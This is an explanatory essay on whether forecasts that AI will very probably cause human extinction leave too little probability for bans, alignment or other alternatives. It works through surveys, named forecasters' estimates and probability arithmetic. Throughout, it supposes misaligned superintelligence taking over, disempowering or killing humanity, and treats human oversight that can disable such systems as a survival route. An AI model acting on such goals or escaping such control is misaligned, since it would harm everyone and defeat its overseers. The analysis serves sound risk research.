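# Does a Very High Probability of AI-Caused Extinction Leave Too Little for Every Alternative?

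## What does an estimate above 90 percent claim?

P(doom) is shorthand, among people who debate the risks of artificial intelligence, for a person's own probability that AI will cause human extinction. Some people use the term more widely and also count a permanent loss of human control over the future, even if nobody dies. Most AI researchers who have answered surveys on the question give a number well below one half. A few prominent writers give one above 90 percent. Their main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Critics have a short argument that such a number must be too high, whatever the details of the case for it:

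1. The forecaster puts AI-caused extinction above 90 percent.
2. Everything else that could happen therefore has to share less than 10 percent.
3. Several quite different things could happen instead. Governments might ban the technology for good, engineers might learn to build it safely, or a superintelligence might have no reason to kill anyone.
4. So the forecaster has given each of these a share too small to be plausible.

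With five alternatives on the list, the average share is under 2 percent.

Many people find an estimate above 90 percent too high even without listing the alternatives. Nobody has ever watched a superintelligence act, and a forecast of extinction depends on a long chain of events, any of which might not happen, so 90 percent confidence in the final outcome seems too high. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, calculates in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* that a person who gives 90 percent to each of five stages should give only 59 percent to all five happening. But every plan for getting through safely can also go wrong in many places, and someone who starts by considering those will find high confidence in survival just as odd.

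The complement of an event is the event not happening, and its probability is one minus the probability of the event. If AI-caused extinction has a probability of 93 percent, its complement has a probability of 7 percent. A partition divides all possible outcomes into cases that cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up to 100 percent. A survival route is a way for humanity to avoid AI-caused extinction, such as a lasting ban or successful alignment. Successful alignment means making an AI system's goals compatible with what people want, at least closely enough that it does not kill them.

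Critics mostly list ways humanity could survive, but the alternatives to AI-caused extinction also include extinction from other causes, such as a nuclear war that killed everyone without any help from AI. A forecaster who puts AI-caused extinction at 93 percent has to fit both survival and these other extinctions into the remaining 7 percent.

### Which event?

We can't judge whether 10 percent is too little for the alternatives without knowing exactly what outcome the forecaster means. Figures are often published without this information. The campaign group PauseAI warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon. Much depends on whether the forecaster means extinction alone, whether the forecast assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, and what deadline it has.

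**Extinction or disempowerment.** Extinction means that every human dies. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over the future, whether or not they go extinct. Many forecasters use a broader term, existential risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) applies it to extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. It reserves "catastrophic" for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population and still allow recovery.

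The broad label covers some outcomes that a layperson might not recognise as doom. *Quick polls on AGI doom* points out that many longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) would count a world where AI takes charge and human welfare rises rapidly as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost most of what it could have become. Suppose an AI does take over and leaves people alive. Someone estimating extinction must give this outcome a share of the remaining 10 percent, while someone estimating extinction or disempowerment counts it as part of the doom. A commenter on the essay by Bentham's Bulldog made the same distinction, writing that alignment by default (the hope that ordinary training will make AI friendly enough without any breakthrough) might save humanity from extinction but not from permanent disempowerment. The possibility that AI might spare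 us is therefore no objection to an estimate that includes disempowerment.

An unconditional estimate covers every way the future might go, including futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence. A conditional estimate gives the probability of one thing assuming another has happened. The best-known claim in this debate, the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarizes the book as claiming that everyone dies if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods.

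A worldwide ban, which Yudkowsky and Soares want, would not contradict the book's claim, because the claim is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence "with present methods." It would also not be contradicted if researchers first found a much better way to build AI and everyone lived. The only outcomes that would contradict it are those in which someone builds superintelligence with roughly today's techniques and people survive.

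The two kinds of estimate are linked by a simple formula. Write E for AI-caused extinction and S for the building of superintelligence:

P(E) = P(E given S) × P(S) + P(E given no S) × P(no S)

If AI short of superintelligence is very unlikely to kill everyone, the second product is close to zero and the total is roughly equal to the first. Someone who is 98 percent sure of extinction if superintelligence arrives, but thinks governments have an even chance of stopping it, has an unconditional estimate of about 49 percent. An unconditional estimate above 90 percent requires both the probability that superintelligence arrives and the probability of extinction if it does to be above 90 percent. Even 95 percent for each gives just over 90 percent. Such an estimate is therefore a strong claim about politics and engineering progress as well as about what a superintelligence would do.

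Real estimates show the same split. The research group AI Impacts lists two estimates that the philosopher Toby Ord made in 2020. He gave a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and a 20 percent chance that humanity would fail to survive in charge of its own future if something more intelligent than humans appears this century. These estimates are compatible because the higher one assumes an event that might not happen. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a 70 percent chance within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

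An event is at least as likely to happen by 2100 as by 2035. If a forecast of extinction has a near deadline, delay is one of the alternatives, because a ten-year pause could be enough to make the forecast false. Without a deadline, a pause only postpones the question, so a critic can count only a lasting ban as an alternative. People who give different estimates may therefore not disagree. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put extinction from AI above 10 percent within the next decade, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites a statement in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent and gave no time horizon.

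The table compares some possible outcomes with three forecasts for the same year. Only the outcomes marked "alternative" share the forecaster's remaining probability.

| Outcome | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction by 2100, if someone builds superintelligence by then | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban holds until 2100 | alternative | outside the condition | alternative |
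| Someone builds superintelligence and alignment succeeds | alternative | alternative | alternative |
| A superintelligence takes over and leaves people alive | alternative | alternative | part of the event |
| Technical obstacles delay superintelligence past 2100 | alternative | outside the condition | alternative |

### Who puts it above 90 percent?

The clearest statement is from Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted in July under his username, So8res (2022), he gave "AGI ruin" a probability above 90 percent "in our lifetimes". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the whole range of human mental work. He argued that many separate things must all go right for humanity to survive.

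Two details of the post matter for the critics' argument. Soares left out misuse, so the figure covers only misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If a human group used AI to design a virus that killed everybody, most definitions would count this as AI-caused extinction, but it would fall within the 10 percent that Soares left over. (He thought the danger from misuse was much more moderate, provided humanity had already overcome the other obstacles.) He also noted that his model assumes an alignment problem and some time pressure, and that humanity might avoid the problem, for example by copying human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI. He thought the ways of avoiding it that he knew of were so unpromising that his unconditional probability of ruin stayed above 90 percent. The critics can therefore fairly raise the possibility of a ban against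 his estimate, since he cannot reply that it assumes there will not be one.

Soares did not define "ruin" in the post. A commenter called titotal complained that it conflated two outcomes, since an AI might well do things nobody wanted without driving humanity extinct. Later, in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares speaks of "literally everyone on the planet dying" and calls this the most likely outcome. That remark makes clear which event he means, but "most likely" is a much weaker claim than "above 90 percent", so combining the two into one forecast would be a mistake. AI Impacts lists his earlier estimate, from 2021, as 77 percent for an existential catastrophe by 2070 from advanced AI that plans and acts strategically. Perhaps he became more pessimistic within a year, or perhaps the later deadline and looser wording account for the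 gap between this and the figure above 90 percent.

It is harder to assign a number to Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. AI Impacts lists his probability of AGI "killing literally everyone" as approximately 1, citing his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. But International Business Times noted that he dislikes giving a percentage, and the book he wrote with Soares makes a conditional claim. To dispute his unconditional estimate, a critic first has to work out how likely he thinks a ban is, which the book's title doesn't indicate.

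*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 percent. Such a catastrophe need not be extinction, so a takeover that left people alive could count toward the 99 percent. Even so, the remaining 1 percent has to cover every future in which AI causes no such catastrophe, and it is a tenth of what the critics' argument allows. Field also cites Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who considers the probability effectively zero.

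An estimate of 80 percent leaves 20 percent for all the alternatives combined, twice as much as an estimate of 90 percent does. On the book's website, in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote a researcher whose P(doom) was above 80 percent, up from around 20 percent two years earlier.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

The largest body of opinion comes from AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One question was how likely progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records.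 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six major venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and screening left 1,580 respondents. On the same general question, the median doubled to 10 percent, while the mean moved only to 18.3 percent. When the researchers pooled three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave estimates of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave estimates of at least 25 percent.

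The question has no deadline or condition, and it combines extinction with disempowerment. No one's probability for extinction alone can exceed their probability for the two combined, so the median for extinction alone would be 10 percent or less. The typical researcher in the sample leaves at least 90 percent for everything else, while Soares leaves less than 10 percent. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey drew on. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. AI Impacts warns that even expert opinion may be inaccurate on a risk without precedent.

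People attending a public event on AI risk at Harvard University gave very different answers. The organisers asked them an adapted version of the question before the event, and the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several likely causes of the difference: the audience had chosen to come, more than two years of AI progress had passed since the 2023 survey, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses. The added word may have led some people to disregard bans and other interventions, which would bring their answers closer to an estimate conditional on no intervention.

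The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, separates the condition from the event more carefully. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe caused directly by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probabilities under two assumptions about progress up to 2030:

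| Catastrophe occurs by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

"Slow" here means that AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and "rapid" means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The right-hand column is therefore the closest these figures come to a panel's estimate of the book's conditional claim. The match is not close, because the forecasts did not assume present methods or cover extinction specifically. But nearly any extinction that AI caused within a few years would also count as a catastrophe of this kind, so the panel's median for extinction should be lower still. Under rapid progress, the median expert also gave a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100, compared with 10 percent for one caused by AI. These experts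 therefore thought that another catastrophe could happen even if AI did not cause one.

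## What do the rules of probability require of the alternatives?

The first steps of the critics' argument are arithmetic, so a forecaster has to accept them. If a partition consists of AI-caused extinction, E, and n alternatives, A1 to An, then

P(E) + P(A1) + P(A2) + ... + P(An) = 1

The probabilities of the n alternatives therefore add up to 1 − P(E), so their average is (1 − P(E))/n. If P(E) is at least 90 percent, the average is at most 10/n percent, which is at most 1 percent for ten alternatives.

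This limits the average but not each individual share. A forecaster at exactly 90 percent could give 9 percent to a lasting ban and a quarter of a percent to each of four other outcomes. Pointing out that these shares average 2 percent is no objection to the forecast. To refute it, a critic needs evidence for minimum shares that add up to more than 10 percent. For example, if a ban deserved at least 4 percent, successful alignment at least 4 percent, and a superintelligence that spares people at least 3 percent, the total would be at least 11 percent, even though each minimum is well below 10 percent.

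Shares can be added like this only if the cases don't overlap, and people also have to agree on where one case ends and the next begins. In *Stages of Survival*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz divides the possible outcomes partly by who ends up in control. In some cases humans keep control and either avoid a catastrophe or cause one themselves. In others AGIs take control, with or without a catastrophe. He notes that people disagree about which case many scenarios belong to, and he considers this an underappreciated reason why their probabilities of doom differ.

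### Splitting the cases more finely

Dividing the alternatives more finely makes the average share smaller. A lasting ban could be split into a ban by worldwide treaty, a ban that the United States and China impose on everybody else, a ban that follows a disaster, and so on. Splitting five alternatives into a hundred lowers the average share from 2 percent to a tenth of a percent but adds no information about AI. The same would happen with a forecast about football or the weather.

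Extinction can be divided into cases just as easily. A 90 percent probability of extinction over the next fifty years averages 1.8 percent a year. With ten possible methods of killing everyone in each year, there are 500 cases, averaging 0.18 percent each. A pessimist could then ask a critic who puts extinction at 10 percent how anyone can be so sure that 500 different disasters average only one chance in 5,000 each.

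People on both sides argue by listing possibilities. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, lists reasons why AI might not kill us and points out that sceptics need only one to be right. A reader commented that one could just as well list the ways AI might kill us, since any one of those would be enough too. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) has such a list for one step of the pessimists' case, the claim that AGI can quickly outperform humans. MIRI calls the claim disjunctive, meaning that AGI could have many different advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, any one of which would suffice. Soares, posting as So8res, thinks most possible outcomes are ruin and survival is a small target. He complained that people thought he saw ruin as the small target.

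Listing the separate ways of solving alignment and giving each a probability shouldn't by itself make the case for doom look worse. Hanania thinks it would, though he admits that "you can divide the arguments however you want". He gives alignment a 30 percent chance of turning out to be easy. However many ways of being easy he lists, the chance that at least one of them is real must stay at 30 percent. If he gave three ways 20 percent each and treated them as independent, the chance of at least one would be 49 percent, and he would have changed his mind about alignment. That might be right if the list reminded him of a way he had overlooked, but a longer list alone wouldn't justify it.

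### Ten horses and a chess engine

Suppose ten evenly matched horses run a race, and somebody gives one of them a 90 percent chance of winning. That leaves the other nine an average of 1.1 percent each. This is unreasonable because we know enough about every horse to say that each has about a 10 percent chance, so the other nine together should get about 90 percent instead of 10.

Now someone gives a modern chess engine a 90 percent chance of beating an amateur. The amateur could win because the engine crashes, because the operator enters a wrong move, because a bug makes the engine misjudge one type of position, or because the amateur happens to have memorised the right line. It is easy to list a dozen such ways, and even if they share all of the remaining 10 percent, they average only about 0.8 percent each, less than the horses got. Yet 90 percent is, if anything, too low, because engines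 have beaten amateurs in an enormous number of games and the things on the list hardly ever happen.

One forecast is silly and the other sensible because of the evidence about the horses and the engine, since the arithmetic is the same in both cases. There is no record of contests between humans and a superintelligence, so a forecaster who puts extinction above 90 percent needs other evidence that the ways of surviving are as unlikely as the amateur's ways of winning. A critic needs evidence that their chances are more like those of the horses. Ignorance alone isn't enough, because giving equal probabilities to cases that no evidence distinguishes is itself an assumption.

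### Routes that can succeed together

The survival routes that critics list often overlap. Governments might ban superintelligence in the same future in which researchers discover how to align it, and anyone who adds up the chances of the two routes counts that future twice. Calculations with overlapping routes therefore need a different method. A sufficient route is one that is enough on its own, so AI causes extinction only if every sufficient route fails. (Survival here means only that AI does not cause extinction.)

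Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, use this structure to estimate P(doom). They describe four ways in which humanity might come through:

- Scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI appears, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- Extremely powerful AI appears, and people can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy us.

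They compare the four to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. A disaster gets through only if every slice has a hole in the same place. Their "doom" also includes near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, but the calculation works the same way for extinction alone.

Write F1 for the failure of the first route, F2 for the failure of the second, and so on. If the list of routes is complete, then

P(E) = P(F1) × P(F2 given F1) × P(F3 given F1 and F2) × ...

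Every factor after the first is a conditional probability. If F1 is the failure of a ban and F2 is the failure of alignment, then P(F2 given F1) is the chance that alignment fails in a world where no ban has held. This chance is hard for people to judge and may differ a good deal from the chance that alignment fails in general. But the formula already includes these conditions, so it is correct whether or not the routes are independent. One imaginary forecaster in the paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, a pessimist, gives each of the four routes a 10 percent chance of working if the earlier ones have failed. The pessimist's P(doom) is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 65.6 percent, which is well below 90 percent.

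To see how low the chances must be for an estimate of 90 percent, take five routes and give each the same conditional chance of success, p. Then

(1 − p)^5 = 0.9, so p = 1 − 0.9^(1/5) ≈ 0.021

Each route gets about 2.1 percent, hardly more than the 2 percent it would get if the five could not overlap. This small figure does not establish the critics' complaint, because it is the chance that a route works after every earlier route on the list has failed. A forecaster may give the same route a much better chance at the outset. Suppose that each of the five routes has a 10 percent chance at the outset and that they would all succeed in exactly the same futures. Once one has failed, the other four have no chance, so the probability of extinction is 90 percent.

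Someone who knows each route's overall chance, but nothing about how the routes depend on one another, can still put limits on survival. Write R1 to Rn for the success of each route:

largest of P(R1), ..., P(Rn) ≤ P(survival) ≤ P(R1) + ... + P(Rn)

Survival is at least as probable as the likeliest route, because humanity survives whenever that route works. It is at most as probable as the sum, because the sum includes every future in which humanity survives at least once and counts some of them several times. (If the sum is above 100 percent, the upper limit is simply 100 percent.)

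Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures and four routes to survival, each of which works in 100 of them. If no two routes work in the same future, humanity survives in 400 futures and the probability of extinction is 60 percent. If all four work in the same 100 futures, it is 90 percent. If the routes are independent, it is 0.9^4, or about 65.6 percent. A person who gives each of the four routes a 10 percent chance can therefore hold any probability of extinction from 60 to 90 percent without breaking the rules of probability.

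Hanania begins with ten arguments against doom that each have a 20 percent chance of being true. Assuming they are independent, he calculates a probability of 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent, that the pessimists are wrong. Without independence, it follows only that the pessimists have at least a 20 percent chance of being wrong. He also concedes that some of the arguments on his actual list overlap, so those are unlikely to be independent. Still, 20 percent is twice the 10 percent that a 90 percent estimate of doom leaves for every alternative. Independence affects whether the probability of doom is nearer 11 percent or 80 percent, but on his figures it cannot be above 90 percent either way. A defender of the high estimate would have to dispute the 20 percent figure itself, or deny that any one of the arguments, if true, would be enough to save us.

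The formula for extinction also needs a complete list of survival routes, because the product comes out too high if a forecaster overlooks one. The philosopher Leonard Dung makes this point in a commentary on Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. He thinks they pay too little attention to futures with many superhuman AIs, in which no single system can destroy humanity because the others would stop it. They count such futures as an unusual kind of oversight, but Dung replies that the label matters less than whether anyone considered these futures when estimating the chance of oversight.

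Adding a catch-all for possibilities nobody has thought of makes the list complete, but according to Dung, nobody can estimate the chance of a group of scenarios without some concrete idea of what is in it. He suggests also listing ways in which AI could destroy humanity and adding up their probabilities, with each one counted only if the earlier ones have not happened. Overlooking one would make the total too low, so this list would give a lower limit for P(doom), while the list of survival routes would give an upper limit. If the lower limit came out above the upper one, at least one of the two estimates would have to be wrong. But both limits depend on the accuracy of the probabilities used. If a forecaster gives a ban a 50 percent chance when the right figure is 5, the upper limit will be far too low, however complete the list is.

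### Common causes

Whether routes are independent can greatly change the probability that they all fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, it is one in ten, so nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many real alignment techniques share ways of failing. For example, all techniques that make a company's AI perform worse would fail if the company refused to use them.

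Forecasters of the 2016 American presidential election faced the same problem. The website FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29 percent chance in its final forecast, while other models gave him 15, 8, 2 and less than 1 percent. FiveThirtyEight attributed the difference mainly to its assumption that polling errors are correlated, so that if polls are too favourable to a candidate in one state, they are probably too favourable in similar states. Hillary Clinton did worse than her polls by 4 points in Michigan, 5 in Pennsylvania and 6 in Wisconsin, and she lost all three. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2016) wrote after the election that the forecast he made with a colleague had been "wrongly, so close to 100%" because they had ignored correlations between errors in the early-voting figures. One election can't prove that 29 percent was right, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes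 happen. But the polls missed in the same direction across much of the Midwest, which would rarely happen if their errors were unrelated.

The routes to surviving AI could have a common cause too. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that humanity turns out to be competent in dealing with AI: governments see the danger early, companies cooperate, and researchers get the time they need. In this competent world, each of four sufficient routes works with probability 0.8. In any other world, each works with probability 0.02. Within each kind of world the routes are independent. The overall chance of each route is

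0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.098

or 9.8 percent. Someone who knew only this figure and assumed independence would calculate 0.902^4 and put extinction at 66 percent. The right method is to calculate extinction separately for each kind of world:

0.1 × 0.2^4 + 0.9 × 0.98^4 ≈ 0.83

The common cause raises the probability of extinction from 66 to 83 percent, even though each route, considered alone, has the same chance of working as before. This happens because each failure is evidence against a competent world, where failure would be unlikely. The chance of a competent world starts at 10 percent and falls to about 2 percent after one route fails. The second route's chance of working therefore drops from 9.8 percent to 3.7 percent. If the second route also fails, the third has a 2.4 percent chance, and if that fails too, the fourth has a 2.1 percent chance.

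Adding more routes helps much less when they share a common cause. With ten routes instead of four, the probability of extinction would fall to 36 percent if the routes were independent, but only to 74 percent with the common cause. In a competent world, four routes are already almost certain to be enough, so the extra six make a difference only otherwise, when each has a 2 percent chance. A critic who lists many routes to survival should therefore check whether they all depend on people behaving sensibly.

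On these figures the probability of extinction is still below 90 percent, and a forecaster who puts it higher has to be more pessimistic about the world, the routes, or both. If the chance of a competent world is 5 percent, and each route has only a 0.5 percent chance in any other world, the probability of extinction is 93 percent. Each of the four routes then has an overall chance of about 4.5 percent. A critic who multiplied as if the routes were independent would wrongly conclude that the forecaster's numbers imply an 83 percent probability of extinction.

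Dependence can also make survival more likely, if one route becomes more likely when another fails. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think an AI accident could lead to a ban. They imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed, development continues, and a stronger AI destroys humanity ten years later. If the technology had failed, the disaster might have frightened governments into a ban. Suppose alignment has a 20 percent chance of success, and a lasting ban has a 5 percent chance if alignment succeeds and a 25 percent chance if it fails. The chance of survival is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40 percent. The overall chance of a ban is 21 percent. If the two routes were independent, the chance of survival would be about 37 percent. The gain from dependence is small here, but it supports the critic. A forecaster who says the routes depend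 on one another should therefore say in which direction.

### Conditions that must all hold

Soares argues for his estimate from things that all have to go right. If something is a necessary condition, humanity does not survive without it, whatever else goes well. Suppose, for the sake of example, that survival has three necessary conditions: researchers find a method of alignment that works, they find it before anyone builds a superintelligence, and every developer uses it. Suppose also that the three together are enough. Writing C1, C2 and C3 for the conditions,

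P(survival) = P(C1) × P(C2 given C1) × P(C3 given C1 and C2)

Suppose survival requires three conditions, each with a 30 percent chance of being met. If they are independent, the probability of survival is 0.3^3, or 2.7 percent, and the probability of extinction is above 97 percent, even though no single condition is hopeless. If meeting any one condition guarantees that the other two are met, the probability of survival is 30 percent.

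Survival can't be more probable than the least likely condition it requires. If the conditions are together enough for survival, its probability also has a lower limit, which is 100 percent minus the sum of the conditions' chances of failing, or zero if that sum is more than 100 percent. If three conditions are each 90 percent likely, at least one fails in at most 30 percent of futures, so survival is at least 70 percent likely. If each is only 30 percent likely, the failures could cover every future, so the lower limit is zero.

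A common cause that makes all the conditions more likely works against the pessimist here. Let the chance of a competent world be 25 percent. Each condition holds with probability 0.9 in that world and 0.1 in any other, which comes to 30 percent overall. Survival is then

0.25 × 0.9^3 + 0.75 × 0.1^3 = 0.183

or about 18 percent, nearly seven times the figure for independent conditions. A pessimist who multiplies three unpromising numbers together can therefore go as badly wrong as a critic who multiplies the failure rates of four routes.

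The table gives the probability of extinction for both kinds of list. Each sufficient route has a 10 percent chance of working, and each necessary condition has a 30 percent chance of holding.

| How the items are related | Extinction, four sufficient routes | Extinction, three necessary conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever occur together | 60% | 100% |
| Independent | 65.6% | 97.3% |
| They occur only together | 90% | 70% |

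Extinction becomes more likely down the table when each route is sufficient for survival, and less likely when each condition is necessary. The claim that everything depends on whether humanity turns out to be competent therefore does not by itself support either side. This shared dependence makes extinction more likely than the independent calculation suggests if any one success would save us, but less likely if we need every success.

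### When one probability is enough

Sometimes dependence doesn't matter. If a single route is sufficient for survival and has a probability above 10 percent, survival is also more than 10 percent likely, and an extinction estimate of 90 percent or more is too high, whatever the chances of the other routes. If a single condition is necessary for survival and has a probability below 10 percent, extinction is more than 90 percent likely however promising everything else looks, and there is no need to multiply the probabilities of several conditions.

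A sufficient route to survival can't be more probable than any necessary condition for it, because whenever the route works, humanity survives, and whenever humanity survives, every necessary condition has held. Suppose a critic gives a 20 percent chance to ordinary training making AI friendly and says this would be enough for humanity to survive. A forecaster gives a 5 percent chance to the leading powers agreeing to slow down and says we can't survive otherwise. At least one of them is mistaken, and they can look for the mistake by imagining a future in which ordinary training works but the powers never agree. If humanity survives in that future, the agreement wasn't necessary. If a careless developer builds an unfriendly AI anyway and it kills everyone, ordinary training wasn't sufficient. If no such future is possible, at least one of the two probabilities is wrong.

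Critics can easily give a sufficient route too high a probability by leaving out part of what it requires. Suppose governments have a 40 percent chance of agreeing to ban superintelligence. For the ban to be a sufficient route, they must also catch anyone who builds superintelligence in secret, and the ban must last. If they have a 50 percent chance of catching secret projects given an agreement, and the ban has a 40 percent chance of lasting given both, the whole route has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 8 percent. A critic who gives the route a 40 percent chance because governments might agree to a ban has therefore not refuted the high estimate of extinction.

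Pessimists make the corresponding mistake when they call something necessary although humanity could manage without it. For example, a reliable theory of how to align a superintelligence isn't necessary if nobody ever builds one. To make the condition necessary, the forecaster has to widen it to something like "researchers develop the theory, or nobody builds a superintelligence, or one turns out to be harmless without it". This wider condition is more likely to hold than the first part alone, so a 5 percent chance of finding the theory does not show that the probability of survival is below 10 percent.

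If every sufficient route to survival has a probability below 10 percent and every necessary condition has one above it, none of these probabilities alone can establish whether extinction is more or less than 90 percent likely. If there are only four routes, each at 9 percent, the probability of extinction could be anywhere from 64 to 91 percent. To rule out 90 percent, a critic has to show that the routes don't all succeed in nearly the same futures.

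## Can a neutral prior show that the estimate is too high?

A prior is the probability someone gives an outcome before considering the evidence in question. Because evidence about superintelligence is scarce, a critic may want to start by giving every alternative a fair share of the probability and require the forecaster to justify any reduction. If each of five ways of surviving deserves a substantial prior, then a 90 percent probability of extinction seems to need an extraordinary amount of evidence.

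The economist Tyler Cowen came close to this argument when he called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine". The blogger Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, reads this as roughly the claim that dying is one of a hundred possibilities, so its chance is 1 percent. Alexander responds by imagining a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, or long dead. We could list a hundred such stories beside the one in which they kill everybody, but nobody would conclude that the ship is 99 percent safe. We have no reason to think the stories are equally likely, and they aren't equally specific. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more possibilities than a story in which their religion obliges them to hand out gingerbread.

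### Equal shares of what?

The rule behind equal shares is the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Under this principle, we must give alternatives the same probability if we know of no reason to expect one rather than another. Keynes immediately added that the rule can lead to contradictions, as the philosopher Norton points out in *Problems for Probability*.

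One of Keynes's examples is a book whose cover we haven't seen. We have no more reason to think it is red than to think it isn't, so we give red a probability of 50 percent. By the same reasoning we give 50 percent each to black and blue, for a total of 150 percent. Alexander recommends 50 percent for any statement about which we are totally uncertain, and his example is "are bloxors greeblic?" Someone who applied this rule separately to "AI will kill everyone", "a ban will prevent superintelligence" and "superintelligence will arrive and spare us" would also give a total of 150 percent to three outcomes that exclude one another.

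A more famous example comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* works through it. A factory makes cubes with sides up to 1 foot long. How likely is it that a cube has sides of half a foot or less? If we know nothing more, three answers look equally good:

- Spread the probability evenly over side length, from 0 to 1 foot. Half the range lies below half a foot, so the answer is 1/2.
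- Spread it evenly over the area of a face, from 0 to 1 square foot. A cube with half-foot sides has a face of 1/4 square foot, so the answer is 1/4.
- Spread it evenly over volume, from 0 to 1 cubic foot. The same cube has a volume of 1/8 cubic foot, so the answer is 1/8.

All three questions are about the same cubes. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand found a similar puzzle in the nineteenth century. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle, and he got 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4 depending on how he drew the chord. He concluded that none of these answers was right or wrong, because the question was badly posed.

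With AI, a critic can list one case of extinction and five of survival: a lasting ban, a technical barrier, successful alignment, reliable human control, and a superintelligence that happens to be harmless. If every case gets an equal share of the probability, extinction gets 1/6, or about 17 percent. A pessimist can then split extinction into an engineered disease, a war fought with autonomous weapons, the destruction of the food supply, a change to the atmosphere, and factories that leave no room for people. Extinction is now five of the ten cases and gets 50 percent. To reach 90 percent, the pessimist needs nine cases of extinction for each of the critic's five cases of survival, or 45 in all, and a list that long would be easy to write.

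We could instead divide everything as finely as possible and give equal shares only to the smallest pieces. That works for two tossed coins, where "one head" should count as two cases because either coin could be the one showing heads. Norton objects that many problems have no smallest pieces. The colours of the book cover form a continuous spectrum, which we can divide into equal steps of wavelength or of frequency, with different results. The future has no smallest pieces either, since an engineered disease could start in any city, in any week, and we could divide a treaty just as finely.

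The principle sometimes works. If a prize is behind one of three doors and we know nothing else, each door should get one third. The rules of the game determine the cases, so we have no reason to count a door twice because it has two panels. The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to extend the principle to harder problems by requiring equal probabilities wherever two versions of a problem leave us with the same knowledge. For Bertrand's circle, that might mean an answer that stays the same if someone moves or enlarges the circle. Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* describes only two possible strategies, which are to show that the problem is well posed, as Jaynes tried to do, or to separate it into several distinct problems. Neither helps the critic much. The first would require a way to swap a ban for an engineered disease without changing the problem, and we know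 of none. Under the second, each list of cases is a separate problem, and the critic still has to explain why we should solve the one with five survival cases and one deadly one.

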